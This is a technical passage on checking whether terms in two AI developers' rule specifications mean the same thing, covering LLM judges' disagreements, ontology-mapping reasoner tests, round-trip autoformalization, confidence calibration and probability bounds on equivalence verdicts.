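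The judges provide the most direct evidence about wording, because they read the same document and assessed the same answers. Out of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Judges who each flagged 40% of the answers at random would agree on about 52%. The paper's Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 means that the average agreement of 72% is only about 42% of the way from that level to perfect agreement.

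In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model provided a detailed outline of other topics. The judge o3 accepted the answer because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories conflicted with the Model Spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. Under o3's interpretation, an answer is accurate if nothing in it is false, while Claude's also requires that it not leave out something this important. If two developers both required factual accuracy but meant these different things, equating their terms would hide their disagreement about the curriculum.

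In another case, o3 was the stricter judge. A user asked for a bank's loan-assessment algorithm, and the model gave a simplified educational example. Claude found no violation, but o3 objected that the answer was financial advice and needed a disclaimer. So we can't convert one judge's readings into the other's by assuming that Claude is always stricter.

These judges also came from three different developers, and each may have filled gaps in the text with habits from its own training. Some of their disagreement could be random variation of the kind that Weng and colleagues subtracted by rerunning prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversight. The judges were models from 2025, and many of the answers were to deliberately difficult requests, so the kappa of 0.42 does not estimate how well current models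 would agree on routine cases.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to decide which principles need clearer definitions or more examples. The definition missing from the curriculum would have to specify whether leaving something out can make an answer inaccurate. To map "factual accuracy" to the same phrase in another developer's rules, a reviewer needs both developers to answer that question.

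## How can a false mapping be caught?

To find out whether two developers mean the same thing by "factual accuracy", we looked for a case that only one reading covers. The case was an answer that leaves out something important. A reviewer can do the same for any two terms, and should do so before equating them, because an existing mapping excludes exactly the cases that would show it to be false.

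### Looking for a case that separates two terms

The reviewer replaces each term with its definition and looks for something that satisfies one definition but not the other. For "irreversible", write $U(y,x)$ for "$y$ can undo $x$" and $g$ for the agent. The two glossaries then define

$$I_A(x) = \lnot\exists y\,U(y,x), \qquad I_B(x) = \lnot U(g,x)$$

An action that is irreversible in B's sense but not in A's must satisfy $\lnot U(g,x)\land\exists y\,U(y,x)$, meaning the agent can't undo it but somebody can. A solver finds such a case immediately, and a reviewer will recognise it as the administrator's file. An action that is irreversible in A's sense but not in B's would have to satisfy $\lnot\exists y\,U(y,x)\land U(g,x)$, which is a contradiction because the agent would be able to undo an action that nobody can undo. A's term is therefore narrower than B's.

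A further search, for a case that satisfies both definitions, distinguishes terms that overlap from terms that have nothing in common:

| Case of $P$ but not $Q$ | Case of $Q$ but not $P$ | Case of both | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Found | $P$ and $Q$ are equal |
| None | Found | Found | $P$ is narrower |
| Found | None | Found | $P$ is broader |
| Found | Found | Found | They overlap |
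| Found | Found | None | They are unrelated |

Any other combination means at least one of the terms can't be true of anything, so somebody probably made a mistake when writing the definitions as formulas.

The result for "irreversible" depends on another mapping, because the symbol $U$ stands for "undo" in both glossaries. Suppose an agent deletes a file that somebody edited this morning, and it can restore last night's backup but not the edits. If B counts this as undoing the deletion and A doesn't, the deletion is irreversible in A's sense but not in B's. The solver ruled out this combination only because the encoding gives "undo" a single meaning.

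So the reviewer has to repeat the test on "undo", and perhaps on the terms that define it. There is no fixed stopping point, but the reviewer can reasonably stop at a term that both authors apply to a list of test cases in the same way without seeing each other's answers, as in Shaw and Gaines's procedure.

Many terms in prose have no definition to substitute, but the reviewer can collect the examples that each text gives for its own term and check whether the other text's term covers them. Prudhomme, De Colle and colleagues (2024) did this formally in *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology*. The Provenance Ontology (PROV-O) is a vocabulary for recording where data came from, and Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) is a very general vocabulary of objects and processes. They took 312 items from the official examples for PROV-O and its extensions and used a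 program to check them against the combined vocabularies. Two examples contradicted PROV-O itself and two others contradicted the mappings, mostly because of technical slips in the examples. However, official examples tend to be typical cases, on which different definitions usually agree, so finding no contradictions is fairly weak evidence that a mapping is correct.

The same study gives a good example of how to handle a separating case. PROV-O and the Common Core Ontologies, which extend BFO, both have a class called "person". In PROV-O every person is an agent, meaning they bear some responsibility for an activity. The Common Core Ontologies don't require this, so a newborn baby could be a person there but not in PROV-O. Prudhomme and colleagues therefore mapped PROV-O's "person" to a Common Core person who is also a PROV-O agent. They note that a program matching labels might get this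 pair wrong.

### Consistency, coherence and conservativity

Searching for separating cases examines one pair of terms at a time. Researchers who combine ontologies also test all the mappings together, using a reasoner, which is a program that works out what follows from a set of axioms. In an ontology, a class plays the role of a predicate, and its members are the things the predicate is true of. There are three common criteria, and the earlier examples of posts and unrecoverable actions show how mappings can fail each of them:

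| Criterion | What it requires | How mappings can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | At least one interpretation makes all the formulas true | Equating both "post" and "internal message" when one source also states that some post exists |
| Coherence | The mappings don't force any class to be empty | Equating both "post" and "internal message", even without that statement |
| Conservativity | The mappings add no new claim about how terms within one source relate | Equating A's "irreversible" with both "irreversible" and "unrecoverable" in B |

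Whether any of these tests catches the false mapping between A's and B's "irreversible" depends on what the reasoner knows. If it has only the two names, the mapping passes all three. If it also has the definitions, the mapping is still consistent and coherent, but it now implies

$$\exists y\,U(y,x)\rightarrow U(g,x)$$

This means that the agent can undo whatever anybody can undo. That claim does not follow from A, although it uses only A's terms. The mapping is therefore not conservative, and a reviewer who saw the new claim would probably notice that it is false.

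In practice, the reasoner might not show it to them. Prudhomme and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide conservativity in general for OWL 2 DL, a standard language for ontologies. They and others therefore check only for new subsumptions, which are claims that one named class is contained in another. This check would miss the claim about undoing unless A had names for "actions that somebody can undo" and "actions that the agent can undo".

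Prudhomme and colleagues' own mappings show that such a check can miss a conflict with what a specification's designers intended. The check found no new subsumptions within PROV-O or BFO. Yet the mappings imply that no PROV-O agent is an activity, because they place agents and activities in two parts of BFO that exclude each other. PROV-O's designers had explicitly wanted to allow agents to be activities. Prudhomme and colleagues knowingly accepted this conflict, arguing that the exclusion was well founded and contradicted none of the specific examples in PROV-O's documentation.

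A correct mapping can also violate conservativity. Suppose A's glossary has the terms "delete" and "modify" but doesn't state how they relate, while B's states that deleting is a kind of modifying. If each term means the same in both texts, equating it with its counterpart is correct, but doing so adds B's claim to A. A's authors may just not have written the claim down, so whoever checks the mapping should ask them about it. The mapping is wrong only if they reject the claim.

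### What the tests found in two data standards

Rovai's study of two British data standards shows how much the three tests can differ on the same mappings. The Information Exchange Standard (IES) is a vocabulary that UK defence and national security systems use to exchange information about people, events and places. The Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM) is the data model behind the UK's National Digital Twin, a project to connect digital models of buildings and infrastructure. Rovai started from 17 correspondences drawn up by hand, of which 13 were close matches and four were warnings about pairs that look alike.

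Turning the 13 close matches into equalities left the combined standards consistent, but 100 classes could no longer have any members. The mappings also failed the conservativity test because they added 218 subsumptions within the standards that neither one contains, for example that every investigation is a state and every offer for sale is an entity.

The coherence test found 100 empty classes mainly because of a fault in HQDM, not because there were many false mappings. Even before any mapping, 39 of HQDM's 229 classes could have no members. One of these was "participant", which the expert list matched with "event participant" in IES. Replacing this single mapping with a link to a broader HQDM class reduced the number of newly emptied classes from 100 to 0. Rovai recommends that anyone who publishes ontologies for matching first run a reasoner on each of them alone, which would also be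 sensible for specifications.

The 218 new subsumptions reveal more about differences in meaning. The same kind of violation also exposed a false friend. In IES, an "event" lasts for some time and has participants. In HQDM, an "event" is an instantaneous boundary without participants, and the class that corresponds to the IES term is "activity". Rovai ran two established matching programs, LogMap and its simpler version LogMapLt, on the standards, and both equated the two "event" classes. LogMap's mappings then implied that every HQDM activity is an HQDM event, so an activity lasting two weeks would have to be instantaneous. Anyone who knows HQDM would reject this, but LogMap's 24 mappings produced 103 violations, and a reviewer would have had to find this one among them.

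The two language models that Rovai tested made the same mistake. Rovai gave each of them 12 IES classes and asked it to choose the best counterpart of each from a list of HQDM or BFO candidates. One was a programming model with 30 billion parameters, and the other was the same model with extra training on IES. They got 6 and 7 right. Twelve questions to two closely related models aren't enough to estimate how often current models make such errors, and Rovai doesn't claim that they are. But the extra training didn't help with this pair, which suggests that knowing one vocabulary better isn't enough to keep a model from being misled by a shared label.

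### Orientation search

The older remedy for mappings that fail these tests is to delete some of them. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* describes a program that finds each minimal set of mappings that together make it impossible for a class to have members. It then repeatedly deletes the mapping that belongs to the most unresolved sets, and can use the matcher's confidence scores to break ties. This restores coherence but loses useful information. For example, if a matcher maps two classes as equal when one is narrower than the other, deleting the mapping also discards the fact that every member of the narrower class belongs to the broader one.

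Rovai's alternative, orientation search, keeps the pairs and changes the direction of the claims:

1. Take the expert's pairs without assuming how strong each match is.
2. For each pair, add the one-way claim that everything in the IES class is also in the HQDM class. Run the reasoner on both complete standards together with all the claims accepted so far.
3. If the claim empties a class or adds a subsumption within either standard, replace the HQDM class with the next broader one and try again. If this leads all the way up to the class of everything, drop the pair.
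4. Once every pair has gone through this, try to add the reverse claim to each pair that still has its original HQDM class. If the reverse claim passes both tests, the classes are equal. If it fails, keep the one-way claim and record what the reverse would have implied.

The search took about 35 runs of the reasoner and two minutes on a laptop. It produced 21 one-way claims. Sixteen of these form eight equalities, five between classes and three between relations such as "is part of". Another four claims go in one direction only, and the last links "event participant" to the broader HQDM class "state" instead of the faulty "participant". The search recorded these counterexamples for the four one-way pairs:

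| IES class | HQDM class | What equality would imply within IES | New claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Individual | An arrest is an entity | 104 |
| State | State | An arrest is a state | 109 |
| Period of time | Period of time | A possible world is a period of time | 1 |
| Particular period | Period of time | Every period of time is a particular period | 5 |

Two of these four pairs have identical names. The counterexamples are the most useful part of the result because someone who knows IES but has no training in logic can judge whether an arrest is an entity, whereas a confidence score of 0.85 gives them no specific claim to check.

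Orientation search has important limits. It avoided the false friend "event" partly because the expert's list already paired the IES term with HQDM's "activity", while the matchers had to find a partner. It also can't find a better partner outside the chain of broader classes. When Rovai mapped IES to BFO, matching "entity" with BFO's "material entity" emptied 101 classes, and weakening the match to a one-way claim still emptied 100. BFO separates things that persist through time from things that unfold over time, and in IES even a person unfolds over time. Rovai solved the problem by mapping "entity" to BFO's "history", a process made up of everything that happens to a material entity. The search could not have reached "history" from "material entity".

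Incompatible sets of mappings can pass the same tests. Rovai gave LogMap's repair tool the ten class pairs from the expert's list. It kept all ten but reversed each one, making every HQDM individual an IES entity. Orientation search had mapped every IES entity to an HQDM individual, and had rejected the reverse because it added 104 new claims. Both results are coherent and conservative. Rovai considers LogMap's direction wrong, because HQDM individuals include activities and IES treats events as separate from entities. But IES has no axiom stating that no event is an entity, so the reasoner could not detect the error.

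According to Rovai, the search certifies the logical form of each mapping but not its correctness as a claim about the world. The results also come from one person's list of pairs and one reasoner, and processing the pairs in another order might give a different set of claims.

### Sources that rule out little

A reasoner can detect a false mapping only if it contradicts the sources' axioms, and many sources have few axioms about which classes exclude each other. IES has 511 classes but no axiom that any two of them have no members in common. HQDM has 14 such axioms, and BFO has 19 for only 35 classes, which is why careless mappings to BFO produce so many visible contradictions. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* (2024) found just 23 explicit exclusions in the DBpedia ontology.

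A set of mappings can pass a coherence test even when about four in ten are wrong. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* describes an experiment that repaired a matcher's early, unreliable mappings between two anatomical vocabularies, for which a trusted set of correct answers exists. Before the repair, the mappings left 5,006 classes without possible members, and 59.3% of the mappings were correct. After the repair, every class could have members, but only 60.0% to 60.7% of the remaining mappings were correct, depending on the settings.

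A follow-up study, *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (Rovai, 2026), compares the effects of different checks on mappings from IES to 13 other vocabularies, several of them about buildings. A matcher proposed pairs, a person reviewed them, and a program compared the class hierarchies on both sides and weakened any equality that the hierarchies didn't support. Before any checks, the matcher's mappings added 526 subsumptions within the vocabularies. The program alone removed all of these, while human review alone left 73.

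The program failed on the word "element". In IES, "element" is a very general class near the top of the hierarchy, while in the Building Topology Ontology (BOT) it means a component of a building. BOT states that buildings are zones and that no element is a zone. In IES, buildings are elements, so equating the two terms caused a conflict and, together with other mappings, left eight classes that could have no members. The program reduced the number to five but kept the false equality because it checked only hierarchies, not exclusions. The number fell to zero only when the reviewer rejected the pair.

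The mapping of "floor" is more worrying because it passed human review, the program and the reasoner, even though IES and Brick, another building vocabulary, use the word in different senses. The mistake surfaced only when Rovai combined the IES mappings to three building vocabularies and BOT's exclusions emptied five of Brick's classes. Removing that one mapping solved the problem. So a reviewer comparing two specifications could test the mappings between them by adding a third vocabulary with many exclusions, even if nobody intends to use it for anything else.

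Rules written in prose usually state even fewer exclusions than ontologies do. House rules might use "public" and "confidential" without adding that nothing is both, because every reader would assume it. Whoever translates the rules into formulas can add such exclusions, and each one gives the reasoner another way to detect a contradiction. But some exclusions that seem obvious are open to dispute. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* reports that two general ontologies, DOLCE and UFO, differ on whether an event can be an object. Translators should therefore mark any exclusion they add as their own assumption.

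Examples in a glossary can have the same effect. If A's glossary lists "deleting a file that an administrator can restore" as reversible and B's lists it as irreversible, equating the two senses of "irreversible" would make any such deletion both reversible and irreversible, so none could exist. A coherence test would then catch the false mapping, which it misses when the glossaries contain only names.

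### Comparing decisions

Another approach compares the decisions that two sets of rules lead to. Vernie and Grabmair illustrate their version with an invented provision on personal data. The provision allows an organisation to keep a person's data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It lists two grounds, that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure, but leaves open whether one is enough or both are needed.

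Suppose one formalization requires deletion if either ground applies, and another only if both do. Write $b$ for the legal basis, $p$ for the expired period and $e$ for the erasure request. The conditions for keeping the data are then

$$f_1 = b\land\lnot(p\lor e), \qquad f_2 = b\land\lnot(p\land e)$$

A solver finds that $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ whenever $b$ is true and exactly one of $p$ and $e$ is true. It reports each pattern of disagreement with as few facts as possible, so that a reviewer doesn't have to reread the same conflict with irrelevant variations. A language model then turns selected patterns into short stories. In one, a hospital holds a patient's records on a legal basis, the retention period expired last month and the patient has not asked for erasure. The hospital must delete the records under $f_1$ but may keep them under $f_2$.

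In Vernie and Grabmair's study of EU law, where language models wrote the formalizations, 304 of the 360 possible pairs had enough in common to compare usefully, and about half of these were equivalent. The others differed by anywhere from one pattern to tens of thousands. Some differences reflected real disputes about the law. For example, eight models' formalizations split evenly on whether the EU AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race from their faces for police use, because only four required that the data also be lawfully acquired for the law enforcement exception to apply. Legal commentators disagree about the wording too.

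Other differences came from mistakes. Kimi K2.5 required two conditions for treating a contract term as not individually negotiated, although either should have been enough. Comparing its formalization with GLM-5.1's exposed this mistake. But both models also wrongly treated the test for pre-drafted terms as a full definition of "not individually negotiated", so comparing them could not reveal that error.

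This method still has the mapping problem, because the solver needs a common set of inputs, which a language model produces by matching concepts. The solver treats each of the most detailed shared concepts as a single yes-or-no fact and ignores any detail below it. In the example about personal data, only one formalization breaks "erasure request" down into the channels a person can use to make it. Suppose the only accepted channels are a letter and a web form, and a patient asks by telephone. The two formalizations may well treat her differently, but the solver can't find this case because it has only one symbol for "erasure request".

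Missed mappings can also hide disagreement in this method. An unmapped synonym ordinarily leads the solver to report a spurious difference, but here concepts without a counterpart drop out, so fewer matches leave less to disagree about. Vernie and Grabmair measured how much of each pair of formalizations the comparison covered. Where coverage was below 20%, 97% of pairs came out as equivalent. They regard this as a default result, not evidence of agreement, so they excluded all pairs below 40%. They inspected the matches by hand and found them mostly accurate, and the errors they describe were missed matches.

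Comparing decisions can test a mapping only if the case descriptions avoid the mapped terms. A useful test case for "irreversible" is "The agent deletes a file that it can't restore but an administrator can", not "The agent takes an irreversible action". The people responsible for A and B can each give a verdict on the file case without agreeing on any vocabulary beyond ordinary English. The search for separating cases supplies the situations to ask them about.

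### Translating into logic and back

Prose specifications must be translated into formulas before a solver can compare them, and a translation mistake can hide a difference before anyone writes a mapping. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* checks for such mistakes by having a language model translate a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. Each step is a separate call with no memory of the others. If a solver finds that the two formulas are not equivalent, at least one step has changed the meaning, and a model tries to identify and repair that step.

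The researchers tried this on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from the state's wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of rules passed the round trip at first, and between 79% and 95% passed after targeted repairs. As a check on the test itself, a separate model compared the English version with the original rule. After repairs, it judged the two texts unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the round trip as for rules that passed.

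So the test is informative, but about 16% of the rules that passed still got one of these bad judgements. Some of those judgements may be wrong, since the separate model is known to be unreliable on legal text. In a small check by one of the researchers, 13 of 14 formulas that passed were faithful to the original rule, as were 8 of 11 that failed. A translation that fails should therefore be reviewed rather than discarded.

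The paper acknowledges that an error repeated in both formulas goes unnoticed. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version and the second formula will lack it too, so the two formulas will match.

The treatment of individual words is a bigger problem for comparing specifications. The researchers included a fixed list of predicates in every prompt, and the English versions tended to repeat the predicates' names word for word. A term can therefore be translated into logic and back without anyone examining what it covers. The formula for "No irreversible action without approval" would contain the predicate "irreversible". The English version would repeat that word, and translating it again would produce the same formula. Both A's and B's translations would pass this way, and a solver would then find the two formulas identical.

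The list for wildlife law has a predicate for animals "protected by code". The researchers deliberately replaced long lists of protected species with a single predicate like this, which is sensible for translating one state's law. But if someone used the same predicate for another state that protects different species, the two states' rules against hunting protected animals could come out as equivalent even though a hunter may shoot a particular bird in only one of them.

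The round trip would be more useful for this purpose if the reviewer gave the model the glossary and had it describe in English what the defined term covers, without using the term itself. A's rule would then return as "Do not do anything that nobody can undo without approval", and B's as "Do not do anything that you cannot undo yourself without approval". A reviewer who reads these two sentences side by side is much more likely to think of the administrator.

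## How does doubt about each mapping add up in the verdict?

Some mappings will remain doubtful even after a reviewer has compared definitions, searched for separating cases and run a reasoner. Many tools express this doubt as a number. If a tool gives 0.95 for each of the ten mappings behind a verdict of "equivalent", the verdict could be much less than 95% certain. Some scores don't measure certainty at all.

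### What a score of 0.95 can mean

A score of 0.95 for the two senses of "irreversible" might mean that there is a 95% probability that they are equal. It might also mean that they share 95% of their cases, in which case they are certainly not equal.

Suppose a reviewer finds 100 past actions that were irreversible in B's sense. Ninety of them were also irreversible in A's sense, but an administrator could have undone the other ten. Atencia, Borgida and colleagues, in *A Formal Semantics for Weighted Ontology Mappings*, interpret the weight of an equality as the F-measure, which for two sets of items $X$ and $Y$ is

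$$F = \frac{2\,|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|} = \frac{2\times 90}{90+100}\approx 0.95$$

The two senses score 0.95 by this measure, but the probability that they are equal is zero because the reviewer has ten counterexamples. If the reviewer entered the mapping as an equality because of its high score, the solver would ignore all ten.

Calì, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, in *A Framework for Representing Ontology Mappings under Probabilities and Inconsistency*, interpret such numbers as probabilities of error instead. They contrast "John is a student with the probability 0.7", where we don't know whether John is a student, with "John is tall with degree of truth 0.7", where we may know his height to the millimetre. Atencia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no shared view of what the weights mean, and that some matching programs use a low score for "I don't know" and others for "the two concepts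 are very different".

The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), a common format for storing mappings, has separate fields for these ideas. SSSOM's *similarity_score* runs from 0 for disjoint terms to 1 for equivalent ones, while the SSSOM field "confidence" holds the probability that a match is correct. SSSOM's *mapping_set_confidence* applies to a whole set of mappings. A value of 0.95 has different consequences in each:

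| Field | What 0.95 means | What follows about equality |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The terms are 95% similar | Nothing, or that they differ if the score measures known overlap |
| Confidence | The mapping is probably correct | They are equal with a probability of 95%, if the score is calibrated and the mapping claims equality |
| Confidence in a set | The creator has 95% confidence in its mappings | It depends on whether this concerns all of them together or the typical one |

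The ambiguity in the last row matters because if exactly 95 of 100 mappings are correct, a mapping picked at random has a 95% chance of being right, but the chance that all 100 are right is zero.

People can still mix up the two ideas when each has its own field. In the SSSOM discussion *Similarity Score*, a user described experts who had matched one ecosystem class to three others in known proportions of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and asked which field to put these in. One respondent treated 0.3 as a subjective probability and said that reading it as 30% of the mapped area requires another assumption, which users should ideally test.

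### Turning scores into probabilities

A score can also be meant as a measure of confidence without being a reliable probability. In *Data Integration with Uncertainty*, Dong, Halevy and Yu (2007) make this point about programs that match database columns, whose scores are meant only to rank candidates. A score of 0.9 means that a pair looks better than one scored 0.8, but not that nine out of ten pairs with that score are correct.

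Scores work as probabilities only if they are calibrated. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* that 50% to 60% of the pairs a program gives a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 should be real matches. They tested this with RoBERTa, a small language model they trained to judge whether two records describe the same thing, such as the same product.

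The model's answers were sorted into groups by confidence, and each group's confidence was compared with its share of real matches. Averaged over all answers, the gap was small, between 0.004 and 0.055 depending on the dataset, but in the worst group of the product data it was 0.93. The model scored most pairs close to 0 or 1, so the groups in between were probably small and had little effect on the average. A simple correction fitted to other labelled pairs reduced the average gap on the product data by about 24%, but the worst gap was still 0.85.

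Other scores are easier to correct. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports that a language model mostly overstated its confidence in its answers, while the scores from an added component, a "confidence score head", were too low. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers of known correctness, reduced the average gap between the component's scores and its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.006. The paper adds that it is harder to fix a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, a problem called lack of resolution. If a matcher gives 0.95 to both a correct mapping of "approval" and a false one of "irreversible", rescaling might lower both to 0.80, but it can't reveal which one is false.

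GenOM, the medical matcher described earlier, shows that a high threshold can't replace calibration. Song and colleagues required a "yes" probability of at least 0.9, but about a quarter of its mappings for tumours still counted as wrong. The mappings include some from simple name matching, which was wrong less often on its own, so the language model's additions were presumably wrong more than a quarter of the time.

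Curators' ratings need checking too. In *PoWareMatch*, Shraga and Gal (2021) studied more than 200 people who matched database fields and concluded that people's confidence is not inherently a reliable measure of whether a match is right. They also cite earlier research in which people became willing to accept pairs despite low confidence as a task went on. *LOUC (2023)*, another study of human matchers, notes that in practice, correct answers are not always available to check their confidence against.

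A formula for combining ratings doesn't solve this. SSSOM's *Confidence*, a guide to the format, proposes one way to combine a creator's confidence $c$ with a reviewer's agreement $r$, which runs from −1 for full disagreement to 1 for full agreement:

$$f(c,r) = (1-|r|)\,c + |r|\,\frac{r+1}{2}$$

A strongly negative review overrides the creator, as it should. But a reviewer who leans towards agreeing can also make the mapping look less certain. If the creator's confidence is 0.95 and the reviewer's agreement is 0.5, the result is 0.85. The guide also recommends treating a missing confidence as 1.0, so a mapping counts as certain if its creator gave no confidence.

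In a discussion among SSSOM's users and developers, one participant argued that neither a name matcher's low score nor a curator's high one gives the likelihood that a mapping is correct. The participant said the confidence field was originally meant to record how much trust a particular justification deserves. The participant also argued that mappings serve a purpose and can't really be true. For comparing specifications, though, "correct" has a clear meaning, which is that the two predicates have the same extension.

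The most practical remedy is probably the guide's suggestion to review a random sample of at least 50 to 100 mappings by hand and report the share that is correct. That share is an average for the whole set, so if the sample is mostly easy terms such as "file" and "email", it will overstate the accuracy for difficult terms such as "irreversible". A reviewer should therefore sample difficult terms separately.

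### From ten mappings to one verdict

Suppose now that the probabilities are reliable and that a solver has proved two specifications equivalent with the help of $n$ mappings. We call these a support set if the proof goes through whenever all of them are correct. (This takes for granted that the formulas translate the specifications faithfully.) Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{the specifications agree}) \ \ge\ \Pr(\text{all } n \text{ mappings are correct})$$

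The specifications may agree even if a mapping is false, for example when another rule covers the only cases where two terms differ. So a 60% probability that all mappings are correct doesn't imply a 40% probability that the specifications disagree.

If mapping $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$ and the errors are independent, we can multiply the probabilities. Ten mappings at 0.95 are then all correct with a probability of $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, we only know that

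$$\max\Bigl(0,\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Bigr)\ \le\ \Pr(\text{all correct})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

At the lower bound, no two mappings fail together. Each of the ten fails in a different 5% of cases, so at least one fails in 50% of cases. At the upper bound, all ten fail in the same 5% of cases.

| Mappings at 0.95 | Lower bound | If independent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
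| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

Only the lower bound applies to the verdict. With ten mappings, we can conclude that the specifications agree with probability at least 0.50, but not that this probability is at most 0.95. With twenty, the lower bound from the mappings alone may be zero.

Small errors in the confidence assigned to each mapping also compound. If a reviewer finds that 95 of 100 sampled mappings are correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The probability that ten independent mappings are all correct could then be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.82.

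A reviewer should also check that the mappings can all be correct together before using these bounds. In the example of the social media and message board agents, equating both "post" and "internal message" made posts impossible. Since posts exist, at most one of the mappings is correct, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If a matcher gives each a probability of 0.95, the bounds put the probability that both are correct at 0.90 or more, when it is zero. Combining the scores differently won't fix this, because the scores themselves are wrong.

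### Errors with a common cause

When one matcher produces all the mappings, its errors are unlikely to be independent. It may rely too much on shared names, or a vague prompt may lead it to treat related terms as equivalent. Errors can also spread through a glossary. If "irreversible", "destructive" and "recoverable" are all defined in terms of "undo", and "undo" has different meanings in the two specifications, all three mappings are probably false.

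Suppose there is a 4% chance of a mistake that makes all ten mappings false. Otherwise, each mapping has its own independent 1% chance of being false. Each one is then correct with a probability of $0.96\times 0.99\approx 0.95$, as before. But the probability that all ten are correct is now

$$0.96\times 0.99^{10}\approx 0.87$$

This is much higher than the 0.60 we get by assuming independence, because the errors are concentrated in fewer cases. So correlation between a matcher's errors doesn't by itself reduce the reliability of a proof that needs every mapping. But checking the mappings with a second matcher adds less confidence if it tends to make the same mistakes.

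Evidence from other tasks suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote sometimes missed a correct answer that a model had given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models don't necessarily give more independent opinions.

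Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. None of these studies tested mappings, so their figures don't show how correlated two matchers' errors would be, but they are a good reason not to multiply error rates. If two models each accept 10% of false mappings, both would accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, but 8% if the second model repeated eight out of ten of the first one's mistakes.

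### Which mappings the proof needs

The probability of agreement also depends on whether a proof needs every mapping or can replace one with another. Suppose A and B both forbid irreversible actions without approval. Both treat an action as approved once a manager and a controller have signed it, and the software accepts their signatures only together. The reviewer is 0.98 confident in the mapping of "irreversible", 0.90 in that of "manager" and 0.80 in that of "controller".

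If the proof needed all three mappings, independence would give $0.98\times 0.90\times 0.80\approx 0.71$. But since the two signatures always come together, an action is approved exactly when a manager has signed it, and also exactly when a controller has. Either mapping is therefore enough to show that "approved" means the same in both specifications. The proof needs "irreversible" and at least one of the other two, which gives

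$$0.98\times\bigl(1-0.10\times 0.20\bigr)\approx 0.96$$

The two support sets here are "irreversible" with "manager" and "irreversible" with "controller". If the mappings are independent, the sets' probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.78. Adding these gives 1.67, which exceeds 1 because the cases where all three mappings are correct are counted twice. Subtracting the 0.71 for those cases gives 0.96 again.

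Independence is less plausible for alternative proofs than it may seem. If two specifications really disagree, every support set must contain a false mapping, since otherwise one of the proofs would be right. Suppose A accepts a signature from either a team leader or a trainee controller, and B accepts neither. Then the mappings of "manager" and "controller" are both false. Without assuming independence, we can only guarantee a probability of 0.90 that at least one of the two mappings is correct, which lowers the guarantee for the whole proof from 0.96 to 0.88.

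Some software for combining mappings doesn't seem to distinguish between needing every mapping and needing any one of them. *Assembly and reasoning over semantic mappings at scale for biomedical data integration* (Hoyt, Karis and Gyori, 2025) describes SeMRA, a program that has collected 43.4 million mappings from 127 sources. It treats confidence as probability. If several pieces of evidence support one mapping, it calculates the probability that at least one is correct, so two pieces at 0.80 give 0.96. This is reasonable if the evidence is independent, but not if one source copied the other.

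SeMRA also infers new mappings from chains, such as $P=R$ from $P=Q$ and $Q=R$. This inference is sound only if every link is correct, but the published formula again uses the probability that at least one link is correct, multiplied by a constant. For two links at 0.90, the formula gives 0.99 before that multiplication, but the probability that both are correct is only 0.81 if they are independent. For five such links, the figures are 0.99999 and 0.59. A low constant could compensate for one length of chain, but not for all lengths. The formula may be a misprint, because another formula in the same passage doesn't give the result described there.

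### How a solver finds a support set

Many solvers can identify which mappings a proof uses, so a reviewer doesn't have to do it by hand. When the glossaries' statements $K$, the bridge axioms $M$ and the claim of a difference $D$ can't all be true, these solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of these formulas that is contradictory on its own.

If each bridge axiom has its own label, the program can list the ones in the core. These form a support set, because together with the glossaries they rule out every difference. The proof holds even if the other mappings are false. Suppose a comparison uses 40 independent mappings, each with a 0.95 probability of being correct. The probability that all 40 are correct is about 0.13. But if the core contains three of them, the probability that the specifications agree is at least about 0.86.

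A core can contain axioms that the proof doesn't need. To remove them, the program leaves out one mapping at a time and runs the solver again. If the result is still "equivalent", the program drops that mapping. The program should also check that $D$ is in the core. If it isn't, the glossaries and mappings contradict each other even without $D$, so the verdict is worthless.

The program can find other support sets by removing a mapping from the full list and repeating the search. In the two-signature example, it removes "manager" and finds another proof through "controller". When it removes "irreversible" instead, the solver reports a difference, so every proof depends on that mapping. A reviewer with an hour should spend it checking "irreversible", even though that mapping has the highest confidence, unless the other two look likely to both be wrong.

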